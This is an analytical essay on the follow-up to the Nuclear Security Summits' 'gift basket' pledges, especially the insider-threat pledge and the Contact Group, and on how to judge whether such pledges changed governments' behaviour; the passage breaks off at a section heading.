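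The IAEA is now updating its guidance again, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The pledge names particular documents, including the fifth revision of the recommendations on nuclear material, and does not mention later versions. Subscribers could treat new editions as part of their promise to keep improving, but somebody would have to persuade them. The United States would once have been the obvious country to do this, but in September 2026 NTI's *Russia and United States Retreat from Nuclear Security* described a "historic lapse in nuclear security leadership" in both countries.

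## The pledge on insider threats

The IAEA has not updated its main recommendations on protecting nuclear material for 15 years, and NTI's *What the data shows* (2026) lists insiders among the threats that those recommendations address poorly. According to the Nuclear Security Summit's fact sheet, the agency defines insiders as people with authorised access to nuclear sites or material who could attempt theft or sabotage, or help an outsider do so. Because of the word "could", the definition covers nearly everyone who works at a nuclear plant, including the guards, whatever their intentions.

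A case in Belgium shows why governments worried about insiders. In August 2014 somebody drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine of Doel 4, a power reactor near Antwerp. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. No radiation escaped, since the turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant, but the reactor was out of service for more than four months. Investigators treated the incident as sabotage by someone with authorized access to the site, whom better fences would probably not have stopped. They never publicly identified the culprit.

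### Help with training and action at home

At the last summit, in 2016, the United States led a gift basket on insider threats. Twenty-seven states signed it, as did INTERPOL, the international police organisation. They made two promises, one about training and one about their own national practice. The IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2024), a later edition of the text, repeats both unchanged.

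On training, the signatories "commit to supporting" the IAEA in developing and running an advanced course for practitioners. The agency already had a basic course on insiders, and a survey of participants suggested a need for something more practical. Countries with suitable sites would try out the new course. National training centres, which another gift basket supported, would then take it over and adapt it to local threats. The pledge sets no deadline for the course and no contribution for any signatory, but outsiders can at least check whether the course exists.

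On national practice, the signatories said that they "will implement measures" against insiders, with stricter measures where the risk is greater. They listed six kinds of action:

- a national policy on insiders, with training for the agencies concerned;
- regulations that focus on outcomes, so that operators think about security risks as a whole;
- sharing information between site security, personnel departments, the police and counter-intelligence;
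- accounting for nuclear material closely enough to notice a theft;
- protection at the site, including access rules, cyber security and a good security culture;
- checks on whether employees are trustworthy, both before they start and afterwards.

These measures work at different stages. Vetting can keep a dangerous person from being hired, and if it continues after hiring, it may also catch a once-reliable employee who has changed. The text suggests background checks, drug tests and psychological tests, along with help for staff under personal stress. A rule that two people must be present in sensitive areas limits what either can do alone. Material accounting matters most when vetting and the two-person rule fail, particularly against someone who steals a little at a time, since no single theft may be large enough to notice. "Security culture" means staff habits and attitudes, such as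 whether they take the threat seriously and would report a colleague behaving strangely.

The list is thorough, but the signatories promised only actions that "may include one or more of the following". A country could satisfy this by running a single training programme, and the word "may" arguably lets it do something that isn't on the list. There was no deadline and no provision for reports. The promise about national practice was therefore much broader than the promise about training, but almost impossible to break.

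### A pledge that kept recruiting

The United States sent the statement to the IAEA on 22 December 2016, and the agency issued it on 9 January 2017 as INFCIRC/908, *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2017). In its covering note, which appears in French in the IAEA's *Déclaration commune sur l’atténuation des menaces internes* (2017), the United States asks any new subscriber to inform both it and the agency.

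Nine more states have subscribed, according to the IAEA's *Communication Dated 22 December 2016 Received From the Permanent Mission*: Malaysia in 2018, Ukraine in 2019, France and Slovenia in 2020, Switzerland in 2021, Slovakia in 2023, and Lithuania, Paraguay and Poland in 2024. That makes 36 states and INTERPOL. The revised text of August 2024 lists 35 states because it leaves out Poland, whose letter the agency had circulated a few days earlier. The circulars on highly enriched uranium, radioactive sources and IAEA guidance each gained two to four more states. Three of the nine newcomers, Paraguay, Slovakia and Slovenia, had never taken part in a summit, so this circular did bring in countries from outside the summits.

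*Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Holgate, 2025) describes most of the 11 summit circulars as dormant and the one on insider threats as the "notable exception", the only one that any country had joined in the previous five years. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) counts three that still produce results, those on insider threats, transport security and highly enriched uranium. The insider pledge does well on both Holgate's measure, new subscribers, and Neakrase's, continuing cooperation.

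The most likely reason is that two governments kept working on it. The United States and Belgium held a symposium in Brussels in March 2019, and discussions there led to an international working group. *Advancing INFCIRC/908* (de Laet and Noonan, 2021) describes a group with an American and a Belgian chair, a steering committee of ten subscribing states, and five smaller groups on national rules, security culture, cyber security, trustworthiness and physical protection. More than 75 people attended its launch in Vienna in February 2020. The pandemic then stopped most travel, and the steering committee held its first two meetings online.

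Unlike most circulars, this one also gave new subscribers a group to join, the Advancing INFCIRC/908 International Working Group. The group's newsletter, *Know Your Insiders* (2021), prints the reasons four of them gave. Malaysia wanted to share experience with other countries. Slovenia, the most specific, planned to include insiders in its sites' protection plans and in national workshops and exercises. Ukraine and France mostly explained why the threat was serious, and none of the four mentioned a new law.

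Meetings resumed after the pandemic. In September 2023 the working group held a workshop for practitioners at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. A second Brussels symposium followed on 5–7 March 2024. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2024), counted over 200 participants from 65 countries, while Neakrase puts the number of countries at more than 50. Even by the lower count, many of the countries represented had not subscribed to the pledge.

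### The course and the 2024 revision

About 40 people from various countries tried out the promised training course at Sandia in July 2019. The organisers cancelled the first full course, due in September 2020, because of the pandemic, and Belgium planned to host one in late 2021. The IAEA now runs a course that looks very much like the one in the pledge. Its *International Training Course on Evaluation of Preventive and Protective Measures* (2026) announced a session for 40 people near Vienna in August 2026 and said the course takes place a few times a year. Participants complete an online module, then work in small groups to invent insider attacks on an imaginary plant and judge whether its defences would hold.

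The announcement does not mention INFCIRC/908, so the course may have come partly from other IAEA work. But the signatories wanted a practical course beyond the basic one, and one now exists, which is reasonable evidence that they kept the training promise. It is less clear how many of them helped. The pilot took place at an American laboratory, and a signatory that sent neither money nor instructors could still share the credit.

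In August 2024 the United States sent the IAEA a revised statement. The original promises stayed in place, including the one to help develop a course that had already had its pilot five years before. The new part commits states to "one or more" of three further things:

- attend, support or host a regional event on insiders;
- use the working group's materials to raise awareness at home, and report the outcome to the steering committee;
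- present their own experience at regional or international events.

A government could meet this commitment by attending one meeting, but only 15 of the 35 states listed in the revised text endorsed it. France, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not, though they remained subscribers. They may have missed the deadline for replying, since the new part contains little to object to. The second option contains the pledge's only provision for reporting, but a state can avoid it by choosing either of the others.

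According to NNSA's *The U.S. and Belgium advance insider threat mitigation at IAEA conference* (2024), the working group next intended to draw up a programme of work to help attract more subscribers. That December it held a webinar on a model used by insider threat programmes (Advancing INFCIRC/908 International Working Group, *Dec 11 event*, 2024). A plan for 2025 to 2027 came out in March 2026. *Advancing INFCIRC/908 Insider Threat Mitigation International Working Group* (Noonan, Landers and colleagues, 2025) makes the steering committee responsible for tracking progress and reporting it to the group. The pledge was therefore still active ten years after the summit, although the IAEA's list shows no new subscriber since Poland.

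### What outsiders can observe

All of this is easy to count because the organisers want people to know about it. The number that matters is how many nuclear sites an insider could now rob or sabotage, and governments keep that secret for the same reason they usually keep peer review findings confidential.

Even somebody with full access would struggle to measure whether the pledge worked. Serious insider attacks on nuclear sites are rare, so a few years without one prove little, and an employee who decides against a theft leaves no evidence. A rise in reported incidents might mean that security had worsened, or that staff had become better at noticing and reporting them.

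So most assessments cover activities rather than effects. Christian and McLaughlin (2024), in *Assessing the Status of Insider Threat Mitigation at Nuclear and Radiological Facilities*, cite the workshops, the two symposiums, and draft guidelines and exercises for testing how well a site is prepared. The exercises could reveal real weaknesses, but a site is unlikely to publish its results. Christian and McLaughlin also work for a contractor that supports NNSA, which leads the American side of the pledge. The IAEA surveys people six months or more after a course to ask whether they have used what they learned. This is closer to a measure of effect, though it relies on their own account.

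National rules are the best substitute, because many governments publish them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's index scores countries on insider threats by looking for five legal requirements. As NTI lists them, they are:

1. vetting that includes drug tests, background checks and psychological checks;
2. repeated vetting, ideally at least every two years;
3. a duty to report suspicious behaviour;
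4. constant surveillance of the most sensitive areas, both by pairs of staff and by technical systems;
5. a programme to make all staff aware of insider threats.

Most of these correspond closely to measures in the pledge. NTI's *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023) explains that the index relies on public information that governments have a chance to confirm. It can therefore show that a country requires background checks, but not whether anyone does them properly. Countries also earn points for subscribing to INFCIRC/908, but under a separate heading, so comparing their insider rules is still fair.

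The 2026 data cover 49 countries with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material, plus Taiwan. Thirty of the 49 subscribe to the insider pledge and 19 do not. NTI names the countries concerned for four of its findings, which makes it possible to sort them:

| Finding in the 2026 data | Subscribers (30) | Other countries (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Requires operators to assess their security culture | 10 (33%) | 4 (21%) |
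| Has no rule on screening staff before hiring them | 3 (10%) | 4 (21%) |
| Has introduced rules on both insider and cyber awareness training since 2020 | 3 (10%) | 2 (11%) |
| Has improved its vetting rules since 2023 | 1 (3%) | 3 (16%) |

The first two rows show that subscribers have somewhat better rules, but this is weak evidence that the pledge improved them. Countries that already had good rules could sign easily, and the numbers are so small that two more countries in the right column would close the gap on security culture. The last two rows are more useful because they record changes made after most subscribers had joined. On these measures, subscribers did no better than the rest, and on vetting they did worse. Canada was the only subscriber to improve its vetting, while Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan improved theirs without subscribing. Some subscribers may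 have had little left to improve, but Kazakhstan, Mexico and Morocco signed in 2016 and still have no rule on screening staff before hiring them.

The evidence from an earlier period, 2020 to 2023, is more favourable to the pledge. NTI's *Strengthen Security Culture & Mitigate Insider Threats*, part of the 2023 index, names five countries that had raised their scores on insider threats since 2020, all of them subscribers: Chile, Finland, Japan, Norway and Romania. But the median score for countries with nuclear facilities still fell to 34, the lowest on record, because France and Ukraine had weakened their vetting. Both had subscribed to the pledge only shortly before. Ukraine had been at war since February 2022, which may explain its lapse but not France's. Ukraine has since introduced rules on awareness training.

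Progress was already slow when the governments signed. Just before the 2016 summit, NTI's *As Final Head of State Nuclear Security Summit Approaches* found no improvement in insider threat prevention since 2014. Ten years later, 32 of the 47 countries with nuclear facilities had no insider awareness programme. Since only 15 had one, at least 13 of the subscribers with nuclear facilities must be without one, and France and Israel are among them. None of these states has broken the pledge, since awareness training was only one item on the list.

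The workshops may have improved practice at particular sites without changing any national rules. A security manager who learns at Sandia how to spot a gap in the two-person rule can fix it on returning home, and the fix would not appear in any index. That would be a benefit, and a likely one for a pledge whose follow-up consisted mainly of bringing practitioners together, but no public evidence shows how often it happened.

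The pledge also covers only some of the countries where insiders could do the most harm. Fourteen of the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material subscribe to it. China, India, Pakistan and Russia do not, and none of the four requires its nuclear facilities to run insider awareness programmes.

Much of the follow-up depends on American laboratories and contractors, and Holgate reported in June 2025 that American budgets for international cooperation on nuclear security were in a "nosedive". NTI says the executive orders on the American nuclear regulator have also undermined accepted principles of security culture. Belgium could keep holding the symposiums in Brussels, but it would need to replace a lot of American money and staff to continue the rest of the follow-up.

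## The Contact Group and the pledges after the last summit

Two governments looked after the insider pledge. Most gift baskets had no similar arrangement, and after 2016 there were no more summits at which governments would be reminded of them. The final communiqué of the Nuclear Security Summit (2016) ended the process "in this format". At the same meeting, 39 participants signed a gift basket creating a Nuclear Security Contact Group, which was meant to sustain the earlier pledges.

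### A gift basket to look after the others

Joining the Group required very little. The Obama administration's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016) required each signatory to name a senior official with enough authority and knowledge to take part. These officials would meet every year alongside the General Conference, the annual meeting of IAEA members. They would discuss new problems, keep in touch with industry and outside experts, and promote and assess the fulfilment of all commitments from the summits, including house gifts and gift baskets. They could also recommend another summit to their leaders.

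Assessment was the ambitious part, because governments had earlier rejected even a template for reporting on their national pledges. But the statement gave the Group no staff, budget or right to demand information, and it did not specify what an assessment should contain.

Tobey, writing five months after the summit, thought the Group might still become one of the summits' most important lasting achievements. Tobey drew on Alan Alexandroff's "iceberg theory", in which the leaders' meeting is the visible tip of a summit and officials do most of the work out of sight. The sherpas had worked together for years, and the Group would let them continue. Tobey also hoped they would find gaps and overlaps in the last summit's five action plans, which contained 137 commitments to support the United Nations, the IAEA, INTERPOL, the Global Initiative and the Global Partnership. But Tobey warned that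 the Group would need sustained attention from senior American diplomats under the next president.

Sources differ on whether the Group began with 39 states or 40. The summit text names 39. Canada, the first "Convener", or chair, sent the Group's statement of principles to the IAEA that October. The IAEA's *Communication dated 24 October 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016), or INFCIRC/899, lists the same 39 states and Israel. Tobey had already counted 40 in September, so Israel probably joined over the summer.

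The IAEA has since added eight letters to the circular, seven of them from the Philippines, Luxembourg, Colombia, Slovenia, Malaysia, Qatar and Pakistan. The agency's index does not identify the sender of the other letter, from July 2018, but if it also came from a new member, the Group has 48. Pakistan, which joined in April 2019, was the most important addition because the Group then included seven of the eight nuclear-armed summit participants, all except Russia. Six of those eight states subscribe to the pledge on IAEA guidance and only four to the one on insiders. The Group probably attracted more of them because a government could join without changing or revealing anything about its own security.

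There is little public evidence of what the Group did with this membership. Its founding text did not require it to publish minutes or assessments, and did not set the Convener's term or say how to choose a successor. A website in the Group's name lists the circulars, and Holgate still used it as a source in June 2025. But Holgate described the Group as "moribund", and there is no sign that it has revived since. This judgment is more credible because Holgate had designed the summits' format and presumably wanted the Group to succeed.

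The organisations named in the action plans have had trouble too. The United States and Russia could no longer lead the Global Initiative together, so its work was suspended and a new body, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, took its place. The Global Partnership has shifted its attention to chemical and biological threats. Disputes among the permanent members of the UN Security Council have hampered the experts who support Resolution 1540.

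In one gift basket, recorded in the IAEA's *Communication dated 14 December 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Finland* (2016), 23 states promised to improve their national systems for detecting smuggled nuclear material. Those that belonged to the Global Initiative also promised to contribute to its detection work. They can't keep that part of the pledge as written while the Initiative is suspended.

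### The circulars and their subscribers

Ten of the 18 gift baskets from 2016 became IAEA circulars. The 2014 pledge on IAEA guidance had already become one, which makes 11 in total, consistent with Holgate's count.

The table counts states only. The starting figures for forensics and smuggling come from the summit texts. "Outsiders" are subscribers that never took part in a summit.

| INFCIRC | Subject | At the start | Now | Outsiders | Latest known addition |
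|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 869 | Applying IAEA guidance | 35 | 39 | 0 | Switzerland, 2020 |
| 899 | Contact Group | 40 | 48 | 4 | Pakistan, 2019 |
| 901 | Certified training | 12 | 15 | 0 | Malaysia, 2018 |
| 904 | Preparedness for nuclear terrorism | 24 | at least 26 | 0 | Malaysia, 2018 |
| 905 | National detection systems | 23 | at least 25 | 0 | Malaysia, 2018 |
| 908 | Insider threats | 27 | 36 | 3 | Poland, 2024 |
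| 909 | Transport security | 15 | 17 | 0 | Malaysia, 2018 |
| 910 | Radioactive sources | 28 | 31 | 2 | Luxembourg, 2018 |
| 912 | Minimising civilian HEU | 21 | 23 | 1 | Luxembourg, 2018 |
| 917 | Nuclear forensics | 30 | at least 31 | 0 | Romania, 2017 |
| 918 | Nuclear smuggling | 37 | at least 38 | 1 | Slovenia, 2018 |

The 11 circulars started with a total of 292 subscriptions and have gained at least 37 more, an increase of about 13%. Three of these came from Jordan, China and India, which accepted the pledge on IAEA guidance before or just after the last summit. Another 24 came in 2017 and 2018.

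Two governments account for 13 of those 24. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 10 January 2017 Received from the Permanent Mission of Japan* (2017) records one note from Romania joining five circulars and one from Malaysia joining eight. Both countries had taken part in the summits and were probably adding their names late to texts they had not signed in Washington.

There have been only ten additions since the start of 2019, eight of them to the insider pledge. The pandemic can't have caused the slowdown, because the number had already fallen from 14 in 2018 to two in 2019. Even without Malaysia's eight in 2018, it fell from six to two. Perhaps every interested state had joined by then, which is plausible for the Contact Group but less so for transport security, with 17 subscribers, or certified training, with 15.

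### The states that were not invited

Two years after the last summit, a CSIS analysis claimed that only states that had attended the summits had signed the circulars. This was nearly true at the time. Luxembourg, Colombia and Slovenia, which had not attended, had joined the Contact Group in the spring of 2017, but the other ten circulars had no known signatories from outside the summits.

The claim soon became less accurate. In 2018 Luxembourg joined the pledges on radioactive sources and HEU. Slovenia joined the one on sources as well, and the one on smuggling, according to the IAEA's *Communication Dated 22 March 2017 Received From the Permanent Mission* (2017). By the end of 2024 six outsiders had joined at least one circular:

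| Outsider | Circulars joined |
|---|---|
| Slovenia | Contact Group, radioactive sources, smuggling, insider threats |
| Luxembourg | Contact Group, radioactive sources, HEU |
| Colombia | Contact Group |
| Qatar | Contact Group |
| Slovakia | Insider threats |
| Paraguay | Insider threats |

Six outsiders, meaning IAEA members that never took part in a summit, are known to have joined a pledge, or seven if the unidentified letter of July 2018 came from another. There are more than 100 outsiders, so only about one in twenty has joined any pledge. Six of the 11 circulars still have no known outsiders. CSIS was therefore wrong to say that no outsiders had joined, but right that the summits' pledges had hardly spread beyond the participants.

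CSIS, which drew on interviews with diplomats and former officials, blames this partly on resentment over the invitations. American officials had intended to invite a small group, but they let it grow so large that it was hard to explain to other states why they could not come. Bulgaria wanted to attend but was not invited. The organisers also left Hungary, Denmark, Lithuania, Romania and Gabon out of the first summit, then invited them to the second. Many of the states that remained outside were developing countries.

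The resentment became a problem when the work moved to the IAEA, where the uninvited states were also members. When the agency's members negotiated a ministerial statement in December 2016, states that had not attended the summits refused to build on their conclusions, and CSIS calls the result weak. Diplomats said that summit participants had become careful not to mention the summits in later proposals. The Contact Group's founding text, however, begins by praising the summits' "significant achievements", so a government still annoyed at its exclusion would have to endorse the summits to join.

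CSIS suggests that inviting more states would have done little harm to the gift baskets. The record of the five states invited late gives this some support. Hungary, Romania and Lithuania were in the more active half of participants in 2014, although Denmark signed only a few gift baskets and Gabon none. Some states that were never invited would probably have signed too if they had attended.

Resentment is probably not the whole explanation, though. Many outsiders have no nuclear plants and may have seen little reason to sign a pledge on a subject like transporting nuclear material. That reason is weaker for radioactive sources, which nearly every country has, yet only two outsiders joined the pledge on them.

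### What the summits had provided

The most obvious loss was the deadline. Before the first summit, many reactor conversions and removals of material needed only final approval, and Tobey argues that each summit gave officials a date by which to get it. A circular sets no deadline, so a government can subscribe next year as easily as this year.

The transport pledge gained signatories faster before the last summit than after it. According to WINS's *Transport Security of Nuclear Materials*, the five original signatories met in December 2015, four months before the summit. They brought in Canada, Hungary and Kazakhstan and produced the transport guides that accompanied the 2016 statement. The pledge had 15 signatories by the summit and has gained two in the ten years since.

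Smaller meetings may also prompt some states to join pledges. Four of the eight states that have joined the insider pledge since 2019 wrote to the IAEA in the two months or so before a related event. Ukraine and France wrote shortly before the working group's launch in February 2020, Slovakia before the workshop of September 2023, and Lithuania before the Brussels symposium of March 2024. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but it resembles what happened with the pledge on IAEA guidance before the last summit. The IAEA's *Communication dated 14 August 2024 received from the Permanent Mission* (2024), the revised insider statement, describes the symposium as taking place every three years and the workshop every two. If the organisers keep to that schedule, states will always have another meeting to prepare for.

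The summits' audience of national leaders is harder to replace. Anne Harrington, a senior American nuclear security official, told Tobey that preparing a leader for a summit educated the whole bureaucracy below, because if the leader had to know about the subject, so did the minister. Sending an official to a yearly meeting in Vienna does not create the same need. Tobey expected the IAEA's ministerial conferences to become the highest-level regular discussion of nuclear security, but worried that they would consist of dozens of speeches that few people would have the patience to hear.

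Holgate reports that fewer ministers came to the conference in 2024, and that states that had long challenged the agency's role in nuclear security blocked agreement on the conference's conclusions. Groups of states still issued two joint statements there and turned them into circulars. So governments can make gift baskets without a summit, although Tobey doubted that they would achieve as much without leaders who wanted something to announce.

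Reporting has also declined. Nearly all participants had issued progress reports for the 2012 and 2014 summits. By 2023, according to the index figures that Holgate cites, only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had publicly reported on their progress in the previous two years. The two groups of countries are not the same, but the difference in reporting rates is large. Governments may also have become less willing to ask for reports. Hiroshima for Peace, which surveys countries' nuclear policies, quotes a paper for the 2020 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which the Netherlands, Norway and South Korea suggested only that states "may consider" joining Norway's HEU pledge and using its reporting system. The Netherlands and South Korea had both joined the pledge years before, but neither had filed a report of its own.

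The end of the summits explains only part of this. Leaders were already losing interest. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, who had been through four summits with four different Belgian leaders, compared the mood to tourism: "I have seen it. I have done it." The number of research reactors converted from HEU fell from 18 in the five years before 2009 to nine between 2009 and 2014, although some of the remaining conversions were technically harder and more reactors closed. A few weeks before the last summit, Obama proposed a 24% cut in American funding for nuclear security cooperation.

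Later problems added to the decline. The IAEA carried out only three of its main peer review missions in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic. Its Nuclear Security Fund is shrinking, and so is the number of donors. Another summit might have helped with money, but it could hardly have repaired relations between the United States and Russia.

The certified training pledge depended less on the summits, because an organisation with its own staff was doing the work. Six governments, with companies and foundations, had set up the WINS Academy, which trains and certifies nuclear security managers. It launched its first course at the 2014 summit. By 2016 it had 560 participants from 75 countries, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 1 December 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016). In the same document, 12 states promised the academy further support.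 Only three more states have signed since, but the certificates remain popular. Holgate calls WINS a "bright spot", but notes that it is unclear how far national regulations require managers to hold its certificates.

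## What the pledges achieved and what they caused

WINS would probably have trained nuclear security managers even if no government had signed a statement about it. Most gift baskets raise the same doubt, because a government can keep a pledge that changed nothing and can miss one that changed a lot. Here are eight of the pledges side by side:

| Pledge | Measurable target | Date | Who had to act | Reporting | Result | Main holdouts |
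|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical isotopes (2012) | European production without HEU | 2015 | Two producers, in Belgium and the Netherlands | None required | Met in 2018 and about 2023 | None in Europe |
| Reactor fuel (2012, 2014) | A tested high-density LEU fuel | None | Each partner, with its own step | Update expected in 2016 | Powder made, a test failed, some reactors still use HEU | None obvious |
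| Countries free of HEU (2014) | None for signatories | None | Nobody | None | Recorded removals already finished | States with HEU could not sign |
| Category 1 sources (2014) | All such sources "secure" | 2016 | Each government | Updates expected in 2016 | 22 of 23 states done or on course in March 2016, no later count | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Brazil |
| IAEA guidance (2014) | Peer reviews "periodically" | None | Each government | Voluntary letters to the IAEA | At least 39 subscribers, effect unknown | Russia, Pakistan |
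| Civilian HEU (2016) | LEU targets for isotopes, little else | End of 2017, for isotopes only | Each government | Yearly, on a template | Isotope producers converted, two reports by June 2024 | Russia, France, Germany |
| Insider threats (2016) | One training course | None | The IAEA, with signatories' support | None until 2024 | Course running, no clear effect on national rules | Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
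| Contact Group (2016) | A meeting every year | Yearly | The Convener | None | "Moribund" by 2025 | Russia |

The isotope pledge has the clearest result, and it was the only pledge that combined a clear target, a date and a very small number of companies that had to act. With only eight cases this could be coincidence, but the pledge on radioactive sources, which also had a target and a date, was much harder to check, and its result is much less certain.

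Formal reporting rules probably matter less than whether outsiders can see the result for themselves. Norway's detailed reporting system produced only two reports, while outsiders spotted the Dutch isotope delay without any such rules.

### The assessments of 2014 and 2015

Two American organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, assessed the gift baskets one by one in March 2014 and again in March 2015. For the 2014 assessment, Cann and colleagues relied mainly on open sources and checked what they could with embassies in Washington, whose answers they used but did not cite. For the 2015 assessment, they relied mainly on the participants' own summit documents, along with speeches at the IAEA and messages from officials. Fourteen of the 2015 assessment's 49 endnotes cite the American sherpa's team, which was then preparing the next summit.

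They described what each group had promised and listed what at least some of its members had done, but did not score the statements. In 2014 they concluded that statements with specific action items had made more progress than vague ones, and they concluded the same from the 2015 evidence. They advised lead states to include at least one clear deliverable, time for follow-up and public reporting.

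This is sensible advice, but the finding partly results from the method. Anyone can check whether a promised workshop took place, but a promise to strengthen security culture gives them nothing specific to check, so the statement looks unsuccessful even if its signatories improved a lot. Cann and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to judge the impact of a statement that lacks clear goals.

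The deliverables they recommend, such as a meeting or a guide to best practice, are also activities. Japan's group on transport security did well by this measure. It met in Tokyo in June 2013 and again that November, when it worked through incidents at sea and on land, and it worked with WINS on a guide. Most of this probably would not have happened without the pledge, but we cannot tell from it whether nuclear shipments became harder to rob.

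Relying on governments' own accounts caused other problems. The 2014 assessment reports that 16 signatories of the smuggling statement had adopted new laws or policies, and that 14 of these had promised to do more before the Hague summit. The 2015 assessment counts 17 with new laws or policies. Both counts go back to the start of the summits, so they can't show whether the 14 kept their promise. Canada is among the 14 but not the 17, which shouldn't happen if both lists are right.

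Officials' forecasts were unreliable too. They said in early 2015 that the Belgian isotope plant was on schedule, but it did not convert until about 2023. South Korea said in 2013 that its uranium powder could help replace HEU in high-performance reactors as early as 2016, but Germany's research reactors still had HEU at the end of 2024.

Neither assessment compared signatories with states that had not signed, so specific promises may look effective simply because the groups that made them already knew what they would do.

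### The selection problem

Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. One group observed that states mostly comply with their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes violations. The group concluded that enforcement matters little, and that technical help, openness and discussion can deal with most failures to comply.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed that states usually comply with treaties but disputed what this shows. States choose which treaties to make and seldom put much effort into negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that governments promised little.

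They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed the district's orchestras. The board member attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation", the equivalent of musical difficulty, to mean how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a government would have secured *b* buildings without a pledge, promises to secure *p*, and ends up securing *a*. It has complied if *a* is at least *p*. The depth of the pledge is *p* − *b*, and its effect is *a* − *b*.

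Whether a government keeps a pledge doesn't show how much the pledge changed. If a government promises to secure 80 buildings and does so, but would have secured all 80 anyway, the pledge had no effect. If it promises 80 and secures only 60, but would have secured 20 without the pledge, the pledge tripled the number of secure buildings even though the government broke it.

But nobody can observe *b*. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the states signed, or from the trend up to then, and they admit that either estimate is crude.

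They also argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model, two states agree to cut tariffs, and each can gain by secretly keeping its tariffs high. As the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. With the numbers they choose, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

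This model fits nuclear security less well than trade, because governments gain little from cheating on nuclear security. But the selection problem is probably worse for gift baskets than for treaties. The lead state writes a text that suits it, other governments sign only if it suits them too, and wording such as "one or more of the following" lets each signatory pick its own obligations. *Gift Baskets for South Asia* (Jamil and Goyette, 2022) describes gift basket diplomacy as an "interest-based approach" to negotiation. That seems right, but a government acting in its own interest might well have done the same without a pledge.

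### A record and a possible cause

The 2014 statement by countries free of HEU committed its signatories to nothing new, since each had removed its HEU before signing. Cann and colleagues nevertheless include the countries that had become HEU-free since 2009 among the notable achievements of the 2014 statements, listing eleven countries and Taiwan.

Their list also suggests that governments did not need to attend a summit to give up their HEU, since Austria, Libya, Serbia and Taiwan did so without taking part in one. A more likely common factor is the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, an American programme that had been helping other countries remove HEU and convert reactors since 2004. Loukianova, in *Improving Nuclear Security*, calls it the "muscle" behind Obama's goal of securing all vulnerable material within four years.

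The longer trend also suggests that most of the progress was a continuation of earlier work, though the summits may have sped up removals somewhat. By Loukianova's count, 16 countries gave up all their weapons-usable material between 1992 and 2009, or about one a year. Cann and colleagues report that the number of countries with such material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, or about 1.4 a year. Any increase in speed is little evidence for gift baskets, because governments mostly promised removals as house gifts.

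The isotope pledge is the one most likely to have changed behaviour. The producers had little commercial reason to give up HEU targets as long as they could buy the material, yet both plants converted. This was a large change compared with carrying on as before, even though it came years after the deadline.

The pledge's effect is hard to separate from the other pressures on producers. The text "reaffirmed" a determination that the four governments already had, and the American law phasing out HEU exports for isotopes followed within a year. Some producers elsewhere were using LEU without having signed a pledge. By 2014, for example, a French company was distributing Mo-99 that South Africa had made from LEU, although South Africa had signed no gift baskets in 2012.

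The European plants would therefore probably have converted eventually without the pledge. The pledge may have brought the date forward, but there is no good way to estimate by how much. It gave the governments a public deadline to defend and assured the producers a supply of HEU in the meantime. The case fits the argument of Downs and colleagues fairly well, because the gift basket that required the largest change was also the one backed by something like a penalty.

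### The case that the summits changed decisions

Even if all of this is true, the summits may still have mattered a great deal. Governments never get round to many of the things they intend to do, and each summit gave them a deadline. On this view, the summits turned intentions into actions, even though states signed what they already intended to do.

Treaty ratifications are good evidence that the summits influenced states. Only 18 of the summit participants had ratified the 2005 treaty amendment when the summits began. Cann and colleagues report that another 26 did so between the 2010 summit and early 2016. Some would have ratified anyway, since ratification is often slow. But an increase this large after years of delay suggests that the summits helped, and Tobey partly credits their political pressure for the amendment's entry into force.

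This argument is stronger for the summits than for gift baskets, since the ratifications fulfilled national pledges. Much of the supporting testimony comes from officials who organised the summits, such as Samore and Harrington. They were well placed to see what happened but had reason to believe that their work had succeeded.

For gift baskets, the effort of lead states is better evidence. The United Kingdom surveyed the signatories of its information security statement and held an event on the subject in London in November 2013. It also kept the statement open to new signatories, and Israel, Belgium and Romania joined later. It probably would not have gone to this trouble just to record what others had already done. Some survey replies also describe real changes. For example, Australia and the Netherlands had added cyber security to the design basis threat for their nuclear plants. But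 both might have done this anyway, because concern about cyber attacks was growing everywhere.

The pledge to apply IAEA guidance is the best example of a text that gained support after consensus was out of reach. China and India did not sign it in 2014, so they would probably not have accepted it in that year's communiqué. A rejected paragraph would have been dropped from the communiqué, but countries could still join the gift basket later, and both had done so by 2016. Late subscribers are more informative than original ones because they had previously declined, so at least their public position must have changed. It is still unclear how much they changed at home.

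Other negotiators have copied the method. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort against epidemics, adopted group pledges called "action packages", and compares gift baskets with the national pledges in the 2015 Paris climate agreement. This shows that diplomats found voluntary pledges useful for getting past a deadlock, but it doesn't show that the pledges led to much extra action. Cann and colleagues point out that the climate pledges, unlike the nuclear ones, came with a detailed system of monitoring and reporting.

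### Whether gift baskets weaken general agreements

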